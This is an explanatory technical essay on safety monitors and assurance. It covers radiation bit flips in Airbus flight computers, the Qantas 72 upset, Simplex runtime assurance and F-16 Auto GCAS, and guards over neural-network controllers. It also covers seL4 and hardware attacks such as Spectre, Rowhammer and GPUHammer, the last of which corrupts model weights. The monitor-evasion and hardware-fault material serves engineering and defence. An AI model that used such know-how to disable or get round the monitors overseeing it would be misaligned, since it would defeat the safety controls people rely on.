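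Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit by storing extra bits alongside the data. In a simple version, called a Hamming code, three check bits protect four bits of data. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit word, and the memory chooses each one so that a certain group of positions contains an even number of 1s. The data 1011 then becomes 0110011. Suppose a particle flips the fifth bit, which gives 0110111:

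| Check | Positions in its group | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3 | Fails |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 4 | Passes |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | Fails |

Checks 1 and 4 fail, and 1 + 4 = 5, so the memory flips the fifth bit back. But if a particle flips the fifth and sixth bits together, checks 1 and 2 fail, and the memory flips the third bit, which was right. Real memories usually add another check bit to detect double errors. Daniels also points out that error-correcting memory doesn't protect the processor's registers and cache, which hold numbers while the computer works on them.

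### Second channels and second copies

A second channel can catch some errors that the memory misses. In a command–monitor pair, the command channel calculates an order and moves the control surface, while the monitor channel does its own calculation and compares the results. A disagreement doesn't show which channel is right, so if it lasts long enough, the computer gives up control and another takes over. With three channels, a voter can overrule the one that disagrees with the other two. Pairs usually ignore very brief disagreements to avoid false alarms, so a wrong order can move the surface for a moment before anything stops it.

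Software can also protect its own data. EASA required this for the landing gear of the Airbus A380, even though the system already had redundant hardware. Daniels worked on that system, and his team kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. The number 20 would appear twice as 00010100 and once as 11101011. If a particle changed one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Pont, 2025) notes that a value and one inverted copy are enough to detect corruption, but recovering the value takes three copies.

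A flipped bit can also do more harm the longer a program keeps the corrupted number. If the program recalculates an elevator command 50 times a second from fresh readings, a flipped bit in that command lasts at most a fiftieth of a second, and the elevator barely moves. A corrupted limit that the program loads only at startup could stay wrong for the rest of the flight. Programs can also reject implausible values, such as an angle that has changed by more than the aircraft could have turned.

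A software update can therefore make a computer more vulnerable to radiation without changing how many particles hit it. The program determines which corrupted bits can move the elevator, how long an error lasts, and whether anything checks for it.

### A hardware swap that changed the software

Airbus described the remedy as "software and/or hardware protection". ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that older aircraft needed a hardware fix and newer ones a software update. But the instructions to mechanics show that the two repairs were nearly the same:

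| Can the computer accept new software on board? | Can the aircraft load it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Load L103+ into both ELACs |
| Yes | No | Replace both ELACs with units containing L103+ |
| No | Either | Replace both ELACs with units containing L103+ |

The replacement units were also ELAC Bs. Mechanics swapped the boxes to install the earlier software when they could not load it on the aircraft. Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft. Each aircraft had two of the computers, so the recall covered about 12,000 of them. Airbus did not state in its alert how many aircraft needed each type of repair.

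The vulnerability appears to have depended on both the software and the computer. Airbus said that the ELAC B hardware was not vulnerable with any software earlier than L104, and that a different computer, the ELAC E, was not vulnerable with any version of its own software. The aircraft's design mattered too. The first version of the alert covered all the newer A320neo-family models with the affected computers, but only those older models that had upturned wingtips or a function that reduces the load on the wings.

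Under the IEC's scheme, a bit flip is a random failure, and a program that lets a single flip move the elevators has a systematic fault. If Airbus's explanation is right, both were needed to cause the incident. The chip's failure rate would not reveal the problem, because the same number of flips could be harmless under L103+ and dangerous under L104.

Airbus has not explained what L104 did differently. Daniels suspects that it added a function the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software kept too few copies of critical data. Pont wonders whether a larger program left less memory for such copies. Both say they are guessing. Another engineer in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, was surprised that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The same engineer reports that Thales, which makes the ELAC, said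 it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

The update was apparently part of a safety programme, since Airbus's list of modifications links it to "safety beyond standard". Going back to L103+ presumably removed whatever protection L104 had added. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order, allows airlines to install other unaffected ELACs, including later ones that Airbus approves.

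### Qantas flight 72

A flight computer can also receive corrupted data from another computer. This happened on 7 October 2008 on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The main account is the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2011).

The A330 had three air-data units that sent the flight computers airspeed, angle of attack and other measurements. At 37,000 feet, one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, and marked many of them as valid. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt into the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

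The computers had a filter for false angles. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three units to check for errors. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the others, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they stopped using that unit. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the program assumed that the next readings were valid. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulation:

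| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike begins | False | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds later, during a second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After the second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The false value of 26 degrees activated two protections. One, which guards against a stall, moved the elevators by 4 degrees. The other, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, moved them another 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

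Each flight computer had a command channel and a monitor channel, but both used the same filter, so both accepted the spike. Their outputs differed only because they sampled the readings at slightly different times. That difference made the first computer give up control of the elevators. But the computer that took over had the same filter, and it pushed the nose down again less than three minutes after the first pitch-down.

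Airbus had judged it extremely improbable that two units would give the same false angle at once. Its reviews and tests did not identify the case in which one unit produced two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which such spikes had caused a pitch-down. A single case in that time was within the rate that the certification rules allowed for a "hazardous" failure.

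The ATSB could not establish what triggered the spikes. The air-data unit's processor had probably mislabelled data, for example by sending an altitude labelled as an angle. The investigators considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, heat or vibration, and electromagnetic interference, including from a nearby naval radio station, and found each unlikely. They had too little evidence to say whether a particle strike was involved. The faulty unit worked normally after a restart, which is consistent with a bit flip but does not prove that one occurred.

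The same unit had produced spikes in 2006, and another unit did so in December 2008, bringing the total to only three known cases in 128 million hours of operation. The ATSB concluded that a rare trigger had probably combined with a hardware weakness in a few units. Airbus still redesigned the filter, because its gap was a problem whatever had caused the spikes.

### Doubts about solar radiation

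Some scientists doubt that the Sun caused the JetBlue incident. Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes Space.com's finding that solar radiation on 30 October was "unremarkable". Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, blamed a cosmic ray instead in RadarOnline's *Airliner Attacked From Outer Space* (2026), a tabloid story that greatly exaggerates the aircraft's fall.

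Solar flares and cosmic rays could both flip a bit, so most of Airbus's explanation holds despite this objection. But the source affects the risk, because strong solar flares are rare, whereas cosmic rays arrive during every flight. Daniels was surprised that the upset came so soon after the update's release, and infers that bit flips are fairly common but that most aircraft systems tolerate them.

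Radiation's involvement is less certain. EASA's directive of July 2026 does not mention it, and calls an ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's preliminary account likewise refers to Airbus's concern about the design of the ELAC software. BEA's notice says the pitch-down probably happened during a switchover from one ELAC to the other. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus cite that notice, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during switchovers, but no investigator has confirmed this.

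A switchover between computers doesn't rule out radiation as the cause. On Qantas 72, control passed between computers because bad data had made their channels disagree, and a flipped bit might have made an ELAC's channels disagree too. JetBlue's record of a pitch fault in ELAC 2 fits that sequence, but it would also fit an ordinary software error. Airbus had published no further explanation when Daniels wrote in May 2026, and the NTSB's investigation was still open that August.

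If L104 handled flipped bits badly, returning to L103+ should solve the problem whether the particles came from the Sun or from elsewhere. But if the fault lies in how one ELAC takes over from the other, and L103+ has the same fault, the recall may not have removed it.

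## Automatic ground-collision avoidance: a small monitor over a complex controller

Each flight computer on Qantas flight 72 checked its commands by calculating them twice, but both calculations used the same false angle. A runtime monitor can instead check whether the aircraft could still recover if the main controller is wrong. It doesn't have to work out the best command, so it can be much simpler than the controller it monitors. Hundreds of F-16 fighters carry such a monitor, which takes over from the pilot just before the aircraft would hit the ground.

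### The Simplex architecture

Computer scientist Lui Sha made the general case for such monitors in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his Simplex architecture, the main controller performs well but is too complex to verify, and a backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A monitor lets the main controller run while the backup could still recover the system, and switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers call this and similar schemes runtime assurance.

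This design is attractive because nobody has to prove anything about how well the main controller works. A carmaker could update its driving software every week, or replace it with a neural network that no one fully understands, and the safety argument would still hold. That argument depends on the monitor, the backup, and the hardware they both use, and it requires that the main controller cannot alter or block the monitor.

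The monitor has to determine which states are recoverable. A state is everything that matters about the system at one moment, such as its position and speed. It is recoverable if the backup can bring the system from that state to a safe condition without crossing any limit. Some states are unrecoverable even though they break no limit. A car 5 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second has not hit anything, but its brakes cannot stop it in time.

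### How far ahead the monitor must act

Suppose the car's backup does nothing except brake as hard as it can. The distance it needs is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², this is 10 + 33, or 43 metres. A monitor built on those figures would start braking 43 metres before an obstacle. The table shows what happens if it still does so when the hardware has changed:

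| Delay | Deceleration | Distance needed | Speed at the obstacle if braking starts at 43 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 43 m | 0 |
| 0.5 s (worn brakes) | 4 m/s² | 60 m | 11.5 m/s |
| 1 s (slow actuator) | 6 m/s² | 53 m | 11 m/s |

The software behaves identically in all three rows. A proof that it prevents collisions holds only while the delay is at most 0.5 seconds and the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s². Mathematics can't guarantee either condition, so someone has to inspect the brakes.

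The designer could assume worn brakes and have the monitor always act at 60 metres. Cars with good brakes would then stop 17 metres earlier than necessary, and drivers annoyed by this might turn the monitor off. Measuring the brakes during normal driving would let the monitor act later, but would add another sensor and more software to the trusted base.

### A gentler takeover

A basic Simplex monitor does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. Control barrier functions allow a more gradual intervention. Let *h* be the margin that remains before the system leaves the recoverable set, so that *h* is zero at the edge. The controller must then keep to this condition, in which *dh/dt* is the rate at which the margin changes:

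dh/dt ≥ −αh

This means that the smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Engineers choose the constant α. For the car, *h* is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, and at a steady 20 m/s it shrinks by 20 metres each second. If α is 0.5 per second, the car can hold that speed until *h* falls to 40 metres, when it is 83 metres from the obstacle, and must then begin to slow. If α is 2 per second, it can hold that speed until *h* falls to 10 metres.

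Checking this condition requires working out how *h* responds to every part of the state, which takes too much computation for a realistic aircraft model. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Guardrails, that avoids this calculation. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin, *h*, along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup a share of e^(−βh). If the constant β were 0.1 per metre, the backup would supply less than 1% of the command at a margin of 50 metres, half of it at 7 metres, and all of it at zero.

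### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on something else, or unconscious from the g-forces of a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force and NASA to prevent them.

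The Air Force had tried warnings first. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner et al., 2012) explains why the warnings failed. They had to leave the pilot time to react, so they often came when there was no real danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. For example, if an aircraft is descending at 100 m/s and the pilot takes two seconds to react, the warning must come 200 metres higher than an automatic system would have to act. Unconscious pilots missed the warnings, and extra training did not prevent the crashes.

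Auto GCAS works in four steps:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on the map.
2. The system scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead, which it bends into a turn or widens to an octagon in a steep dive. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
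3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, by rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5 g.
4. If any part of that path touches the terrain, it commands the recovery.

Step 3 predicts the recovery maneuver, so the system waits to act until recovery is about to become impossible. This is the Simplex rule, with the pilot as the complex controller. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* similarly divides the design into a monitor and an avoidance controller.

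The prediction depends on the aircraft's performance, just as the car's prediction depended on its brakes. By a rough calculation, an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses about 135 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up. If it managed only 4 g, it would lose nearly 180 metres. It loses another 100 metres for each second it spends rolling its wings level before the pull-up.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

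Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. When two conflict, the higher one takes precedence, so the system stays inactive if a recovery might endanger the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

The purpose of the system comes last because a pilot seldom needs rescuing, whereas the system runs throughout nearly every flight, and a false pull-up in close formation could itself kill someone. Pilots would also probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which tests its method in simulation, defines "last moment" more exactly. For an activation to be justified, the recovery must, among other things, push at least one control to its limit.

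The order of priorities also determines which hardware must be most reliable. The part that commands the recovery runs on the flight control computer, which has several redundant channels. The terrain map and the predictions may run on ordinary equipment without a backup. Integrity monitors inside the flight control computer check that equipment for faults and block the recovery if they find one. The claim that the system will not cause a crash therefore has a fairly small trusted base, while the claim that it will prevent a crash also depends on the map, the navigation, and every computer in between.

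As with Uber's and Volvo's brakes, the engineers had to decide which controller should take priority. Pilots insisted on final authority, so an early test version always let them override the recovery. The team changed its mind after testing. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, quotes Mark Skoog's finding that "even the slightest override" in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. According to Lockheed Martin, pilots can still override the system in service, and they can also disable it. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the system warns pilots with a sound and converging arrows on the display before it takes over.

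### The record so far

Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the arithmetic used for reactor trips lets us be 95% confident that no more than about one recovery in 560 fails. That rate would be poor for a reactor's only protection system, but it is excellent for a pilot who would otherwise die.

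In the latest count, the manufacturer credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave the same numbers as minimums in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, which may be an older total.

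Any such count involves judgement, because nobody can be sure what the pilot would have done. Three F-22 fighters made automatic recoveries between 2016 and 2021. *Software Saves Lives* (The Mobility Forum, 2022) reports that Lockheed Martin considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. Some rescues leave little doubt, though. In one, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the system had already begun to level the wings and raise the nose when he regained consciousness and pulled harder.

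The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this type. That figure can't include most landing crashes, because Auto GCAS goes into standby when the pilot lowers the landing gear. An aircraft has to approach the ground to land, and Griffin and colleagues found that a system able to distinguish good approaches from bad ones would probably produce too many false recoveries, so they suggested automatic landing aids instead. Auto GCAS also does not account for other aircraft, for which Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system.

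### New hardware for old aircraft

Auto GCAS is a software update, as the laboratory describes it, only for aircraft that already have suitable hardware. Engineers demonstrated a version on an ordinary F-16 in 1998, but the equipment it needed was too expensive to install across the fleet. Upgrades between 2000 and 2005 removed that obstacle for F-16s with digital flight controls.

In 2012, about 1,400 older F-16s worldwide still had analogue flight control computers. Their circuits combined the pilot's inputs with sensor readings to move the control surfaces, and had no processor or program to update. Replacing the whole computer would have cost too much, and changing its circuits would have meant retesting whether the aircraft was safe to fly.

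The engineers put a small digital processor into a spare slot in each of the computer's four redundant branches. They redesigned the board that connects the cards, modified the power supplies, and linked the processors to each other and to the rest of the aircraft. The processors add their commands to the pilot's stick and pedal signals before these reach the analogue circuits, and can cancel the pilot's input when necessary. The analogue circuits stabilise the aircraft as before. This was sensible co-design because the engineers could add the new function without reopening the safety case for the old one.

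Installing the system has also taken a long time. Taiwan asked for it after an F-16 flew into a mountain in 2018, and its older aircraft need new wiring and software as well as the hybrid computer. After another F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reported that the defence minister hoped to begin installation by the end of 2026 and complete it by the end of 2027. A former instructor warned against blaming that crash on the missing system. Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it can't work if that computer has failed. In October, 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reported that the United States had released the new flight-control software for joint testing in July.

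### Learned controllers on the X-62A

A monitor that makes no assumptions about the pilot should also work when the pilot is a neural network. The US Air Force can test this on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and to be flown by experimental software.

*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) traces how learned controllers reached the X-62A. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight companies to build programs for simulated dogfights, and in 2020 the best program beat an expert human pilot. Its developers later loaded a learned controller onto the X-62A, which flew several sorties against simulated opponents. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, ready to take control.

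These flights showed that a learned controller can fly a real fighter through violent manoeuvres, but not that it could fight a real opponent. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A's tests did not involve real-world sensors, electronic interference, or uncooperative adversaries. The tests also do not show how safe the aircraft would have been with only an automatic monitor, because people were there to back it up.

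Singletary and colleagues tested their Guardrails on the same aircraft in September 2024, this time with a human at the controls. In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. For instance, Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly below and above those limits.

The g-force test is the most instructive because the real aircraft exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, which the engineers' model did not predict. The model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. In it, the g-force never overshoots the command, so capping the command is enough to keep the aircraft within its limits. The engineers attribute the excess to lag in the actuators. It was harmless with an upper limit of 4 g, but it would matter more if the limit were the strength of the wing.

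Engineers have combined the two lines of work in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a barrier-based monitor over a neural network that was flying a detailed model of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a planned formation flight in which a monitor also prevents collisions, but a human safety pilot is ready to take over at any time. Keeping a pilot ready seems right for a first test, although a successful flight would then provide little evidence about the monitor by itself.

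### Guards that have to see

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a general argument for surrounding AI with simpler guards. They doubt that anyone can yet give strong assurance for a neural network itself, because testing is not enough and nobody understands its inner workings well enough. They would therefore trust the network as little as possible and rely on guards that engineers can verify by established methods.

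Their easy case is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, and an ordinary guidance system can steer it back, so the guard needs no machine learning. If engineers can show that this guard is probably free of faults, the argument that Littlewood and Rushby made for a simple reactor channel also applies to the drone.

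Auto GCAS belongs with the drone, because hills stay where they are and a stored map can take the place of eyesight. But no map shows a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect the people and vehicles around it, and the best known ways of doing so use machine learning. The guard may then be as hard to verify as the system it guards:

| How the guard perceives the world | Strength of assurance |
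|---|---|
| Conventional sensors and software only | Strong, for the hazards it can detect |
| The main AI's own picture of the scene | None, because both miss the same pedestrian |
| A separate AI's picture, with no cross-checking | None, though it may help in practice |
| One picture built from several different AI systems | Weak |

A simple emergency brake can work as the first row describes, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this leaves out many kinds of crashes. One study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and forward collisions account for only some of these. In tests by the American Automobile Association, emergency braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at intersections.

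A simple guard can also intervene unnecessarily. Suppose the main system correctly identifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car hard. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a middle layer, a second AI system with its own way of perceiving the road, which might change lanes early to avoid the object. That layer doesn't need strong assurance, because its purpose is to make emergency stops rare enough for people to tolerate.

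This is a good design, but the middle layer can't extend what the simple guard covers. If the emergency brake only prevents forward collisions, the strong claim applies only to those, and protection against the rest still depends on machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the task so that a simple guard is enough. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't have to recognise pedestrians. That gives up much of what people want from a self-driving vehicle, but it may be the only option at present for an operator who needs strong assurance.

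### Putting the guard in separate hardware

Some engineers propose moving the guard off the computer that runs the AI, as others have proposed for AI agents in data centres. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* describes a design that places limiting circuits next to the actuators and uses an FPGA to enforce the rules for joint action by several machines, while leaving the reasoning in software. The software sends the FPGA short records containing, for example, a topic, a sender, a confidence level and an expiry time. The FPGA can discard an expired record, or hold back an action until enough machines agree or a person approves it.

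The design is untested. The paper describes it as conceptual and presents no complete prototype or performance measurements. It also leaves open how to change the rules safely when machines join, leave or fail during a mission.

Fixed circuits could solve part of the braking problem, because their timing is more predictable than that of software sharing a busy processor. They would make the guard's share of the 0.5-second delay easier to guarantee, but they wouldn't compensate for worn brakes. The chip wouldn't solve the perception problem either, since it works on records that the software has already interpreted. If the software fails to detect a person, the vehicle can still hit them even when the chip enforces every rule correctly. An analogue limit on thrust needs no such interpretation, but like the conveyor's fuse it can't adapt, so it would be the same on an empty road as in front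 of a school.

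## The verified kernel seL4: what a software proof assumes about the chip

A runtime monitor is no use if the controller it watches can rewrite it, switch it off or deny it processor time. When the two share a computer, the operating system's kernel has to keep them apart. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) defines the kernel as the part of the system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. A fault in the kernel can undermine everything else on the machine, including a faultless monitor.

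The seL4 kernel is the strongest case for relying on software, because a mathematical proof shows that its code does what its specification says. The proof has held up well since 2009. But it assumes that the processor and memory behave as documented, and researchers have since found several ways in which real chips do not.

### What the proof establishes

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it keeps as little as possible in privileged mode. Even the drivers for network cards run as ordinary programs. One program can affect another only if it holds a capability, a token kept by the kernel that names an object and lists what the holder may do with it. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a thread (one running sequence of instructions) cannot start or stop another thread without a capability for it. A designer can therefore give the monitor a capability to stop the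 main controller, and give the controller no capability over the monitor.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The first, an abstract specification, gives the effect of each request a program can make. The second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code itself. People wrote the proofs that each lower level does only what the level above allows, and a computer checked them. Whatever holds for the abstract specification therefore also holds for the code. For example, no request from a hostile program can crash the kernel or send it into an endless loop.

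Later proofs cover isolation. If the designer has set up the capabilities properly, no program can change another's data without permission or gain more authority than the design gives it. An automated check shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The researchers also calculated an upper limit on the kernel's response time, which matters for a monitor that has to act before a deadline.

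The specification could still be wrong, but Klein and colleagues point out that it is a third as long as the C code and much simpler to reason about. A kernel is also well suited to proof, because "keep these two programs apart" is far easier to state precisely than what Boeing required of MCAS.

### Twenty years of work for 10,000 lines

The first version of seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof had 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only 6.

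Verification found 144 defects in seL4's C code, in addition to 16 that student projects and work on a version for another processor had found before verification began in earnest. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the hardware used the value 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but the code checked for zero. Many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

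A proof also takes away some of the flexibility that makes software attractive. Local optimisations to seL4 took little effort to re-verify. But one new feature, which changed less than 5% of the code, broke so many of the properties the proof relied on that repairing the proof took a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. That is a reasonable amount of work for a kernel that rarely changes, but it would be too much for driving software that its makers update every week.

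### The written assumptions

Anyone can read what the proof takes for granted, because the project publishes a list. The main items in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* are:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The chip works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Handwritten assembly | About 340 lines for ARM processors are correct |
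| Memory management | The kernel uses the chip's caches and address translation properly, and they don't affect its behaviour |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel into a correct starting state |
| Devices | No device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel |
| Timing | For secrecy only, the model includes every channel through which information can leak |

The developers know the last assumption is false. Their secrecy proof leaves out timing, so a program may still learn something about a neighbouring program from how long its own operations take.

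Many network cards and graphics processors can write to memory without going through the main processor, so a faulty or compromised one could overwrite the kernel. The designer therefore has to verify the drivers for these devices or use a circuit called an IOMMU to limit the memory each device can reach.

The proofs also cover only certain versions of the kernel. The version that runs on several processor cores at once, for example, has no full proof. A flipped bit, such as the one Airbus suspects in its flight computers, also means the proof's predictions no longer hold until something corrects the bit. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions.

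### The Little Bird helicopter

The best practical test of seL4 came from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its main aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, a red team of professional hackers broke into the original version. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that this took less than an hour. The hackers could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere they liked.

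The helicopter had two computers. A flight computer kept it stable and moved the controls, and a mission computer talked to the ground, planned the route and ran the camera. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages:

1. They put all the old software into one virtual machine on top of seL4, which added no security but made the next steps possible.
2. They split it into separate partitions with only narrow channels between them.
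3. They rewrote the critical parts, including the code that checks whether a command is genuine, mostly in a language that prevents common memory errors.
4. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own partition, and assumed that an attacker could take it over.

The red team then got all the source code and design documents, and six weeks to break in. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the hackers could not get in remotely. They then received full administrator rights inside the camera partition, as if they had already broken into it. They could wreck the camera software, but could not leave the partition or disrupt the flight.

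In February 2017, the engineers repeated the test in the air with people on board. Compromised camera software tried to change the helicopter's route, and a USB stick carried a virus into the system, but neither affected safe flight. By then, the helicopter also had a geofence, a monitor that applies the Simplex idea by keeping the aircraft inside a permitted area whatever the rest of the software commands. The engineers had proved the monitor's code correct and relied on seL4 to stop other programs from tampering with it.

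### What the helicopter test left out

Fisher and colleagues explain that HACMS assumed correct hardware and excluded attackers with physical access, so the tests provide no evidence about faults in the chip. It also excluded radio jamming. The designers treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even an order to crash, because they didn't want to limit what an operator could do with a military aircraft.

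The flight computer ran a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because only the mission computer could reach the flight computer. They don't specify which build of seL4 flew on the helicopter. The original mission computer had an x86 processor, but according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the whole chain of proofs was then current only for ARMv7. The helicopter may therefore have flown with weaker guarantees than the project's best.

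Six weeks without a break-in is impressive, but we can't estimate a failure probability from it as we can from reactor tests. Those tests draw demands at random, whereas hackers choose the inputs they think most likely to work, and a better team might choose differently. DARPA's *HACMS*, a promotional case study, adds that nobody has hacked the system to this day. It is hard to give this claim much weight without knowing how many people have seriously tried.

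Isolation also doesn't ensure that the data programs are allowed to exchange is accurate. A hijacked camera could still send false information to the mission software, so that software had to check it. Similarly, a verified kernel would have passed the 737 MAX's false vane reading to MCAS unchanged.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two hardware weaknesses, Spectre and Meltdown, that let programs obtain data they had no permission to read. Both come from a technique for speeding up processors. Reading from main memory is slow for a processor, so it predicts what it will have to do next and starts on it. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results.

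However, the discarded work leaves traces. It may have brought data into the processor's cache, where it is faster to read. By measuring read times, a program can sometimes work out what data the discarded work touched.

In Meltdown, affected processors use data in this provisional work before enforcing the ban on reading it. In Spectre, an attacker influences the processor's guesses so that another program provisionally handles its own secrets in a way that leaves traces. In both cases, the operating system may have set every permission correctly, and the processor produces the right final results, which is all its documentation specifies.

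Operating systems could block Meltdown by hiding the kernel's memory while other programs ran, though this slowed computers somewhat, and manufacturers fixed the flaw in later chips. Spectre has been harder to remove because it exploits the processor's guessing itself, and researchers have kept finding variants.

Neither attack contradicts the seL4 proofs, since the secrecy theorem excluded timing from the beginning, but secrets can still leak. Spectre and Meltdown only read data, so they can't directly switch off a monitor. But the Little Bird obeyed any command with valid cryptographic credentials, so an attacker who could read the key from memory could have sent valid commands and taken control.

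### Rowhammer

Rowhammer is a more direct threat to a monitor because it changes data. A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row can make charge leak from cells in the next row until a bit flips. This lets a program change memory it has no permission to access.

Denser memory has made bits easier to flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in one generation of memory to 10,000 in the next, and to 4,800 in a low-power type. Manufacturers added defences that refresh the neighbours of heavily accessed rows, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

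Lin and colleagues were the first to produce such flips in the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They obtained only eight flips on an Nvidia A6000, but a single flip was enough to reduce accuracy by between 56 and 80 percentage points in each of five image-recognition networks. In one example on their project website, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%.

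One bit can do so much because these networks store each weight, a number learned in training, as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. The flip hit the highest bit of the exponent, which turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768 and swamps everything the network calculates from it. The program hasn't changed, so a proof of its code would still be valid even though the answers were worthless.

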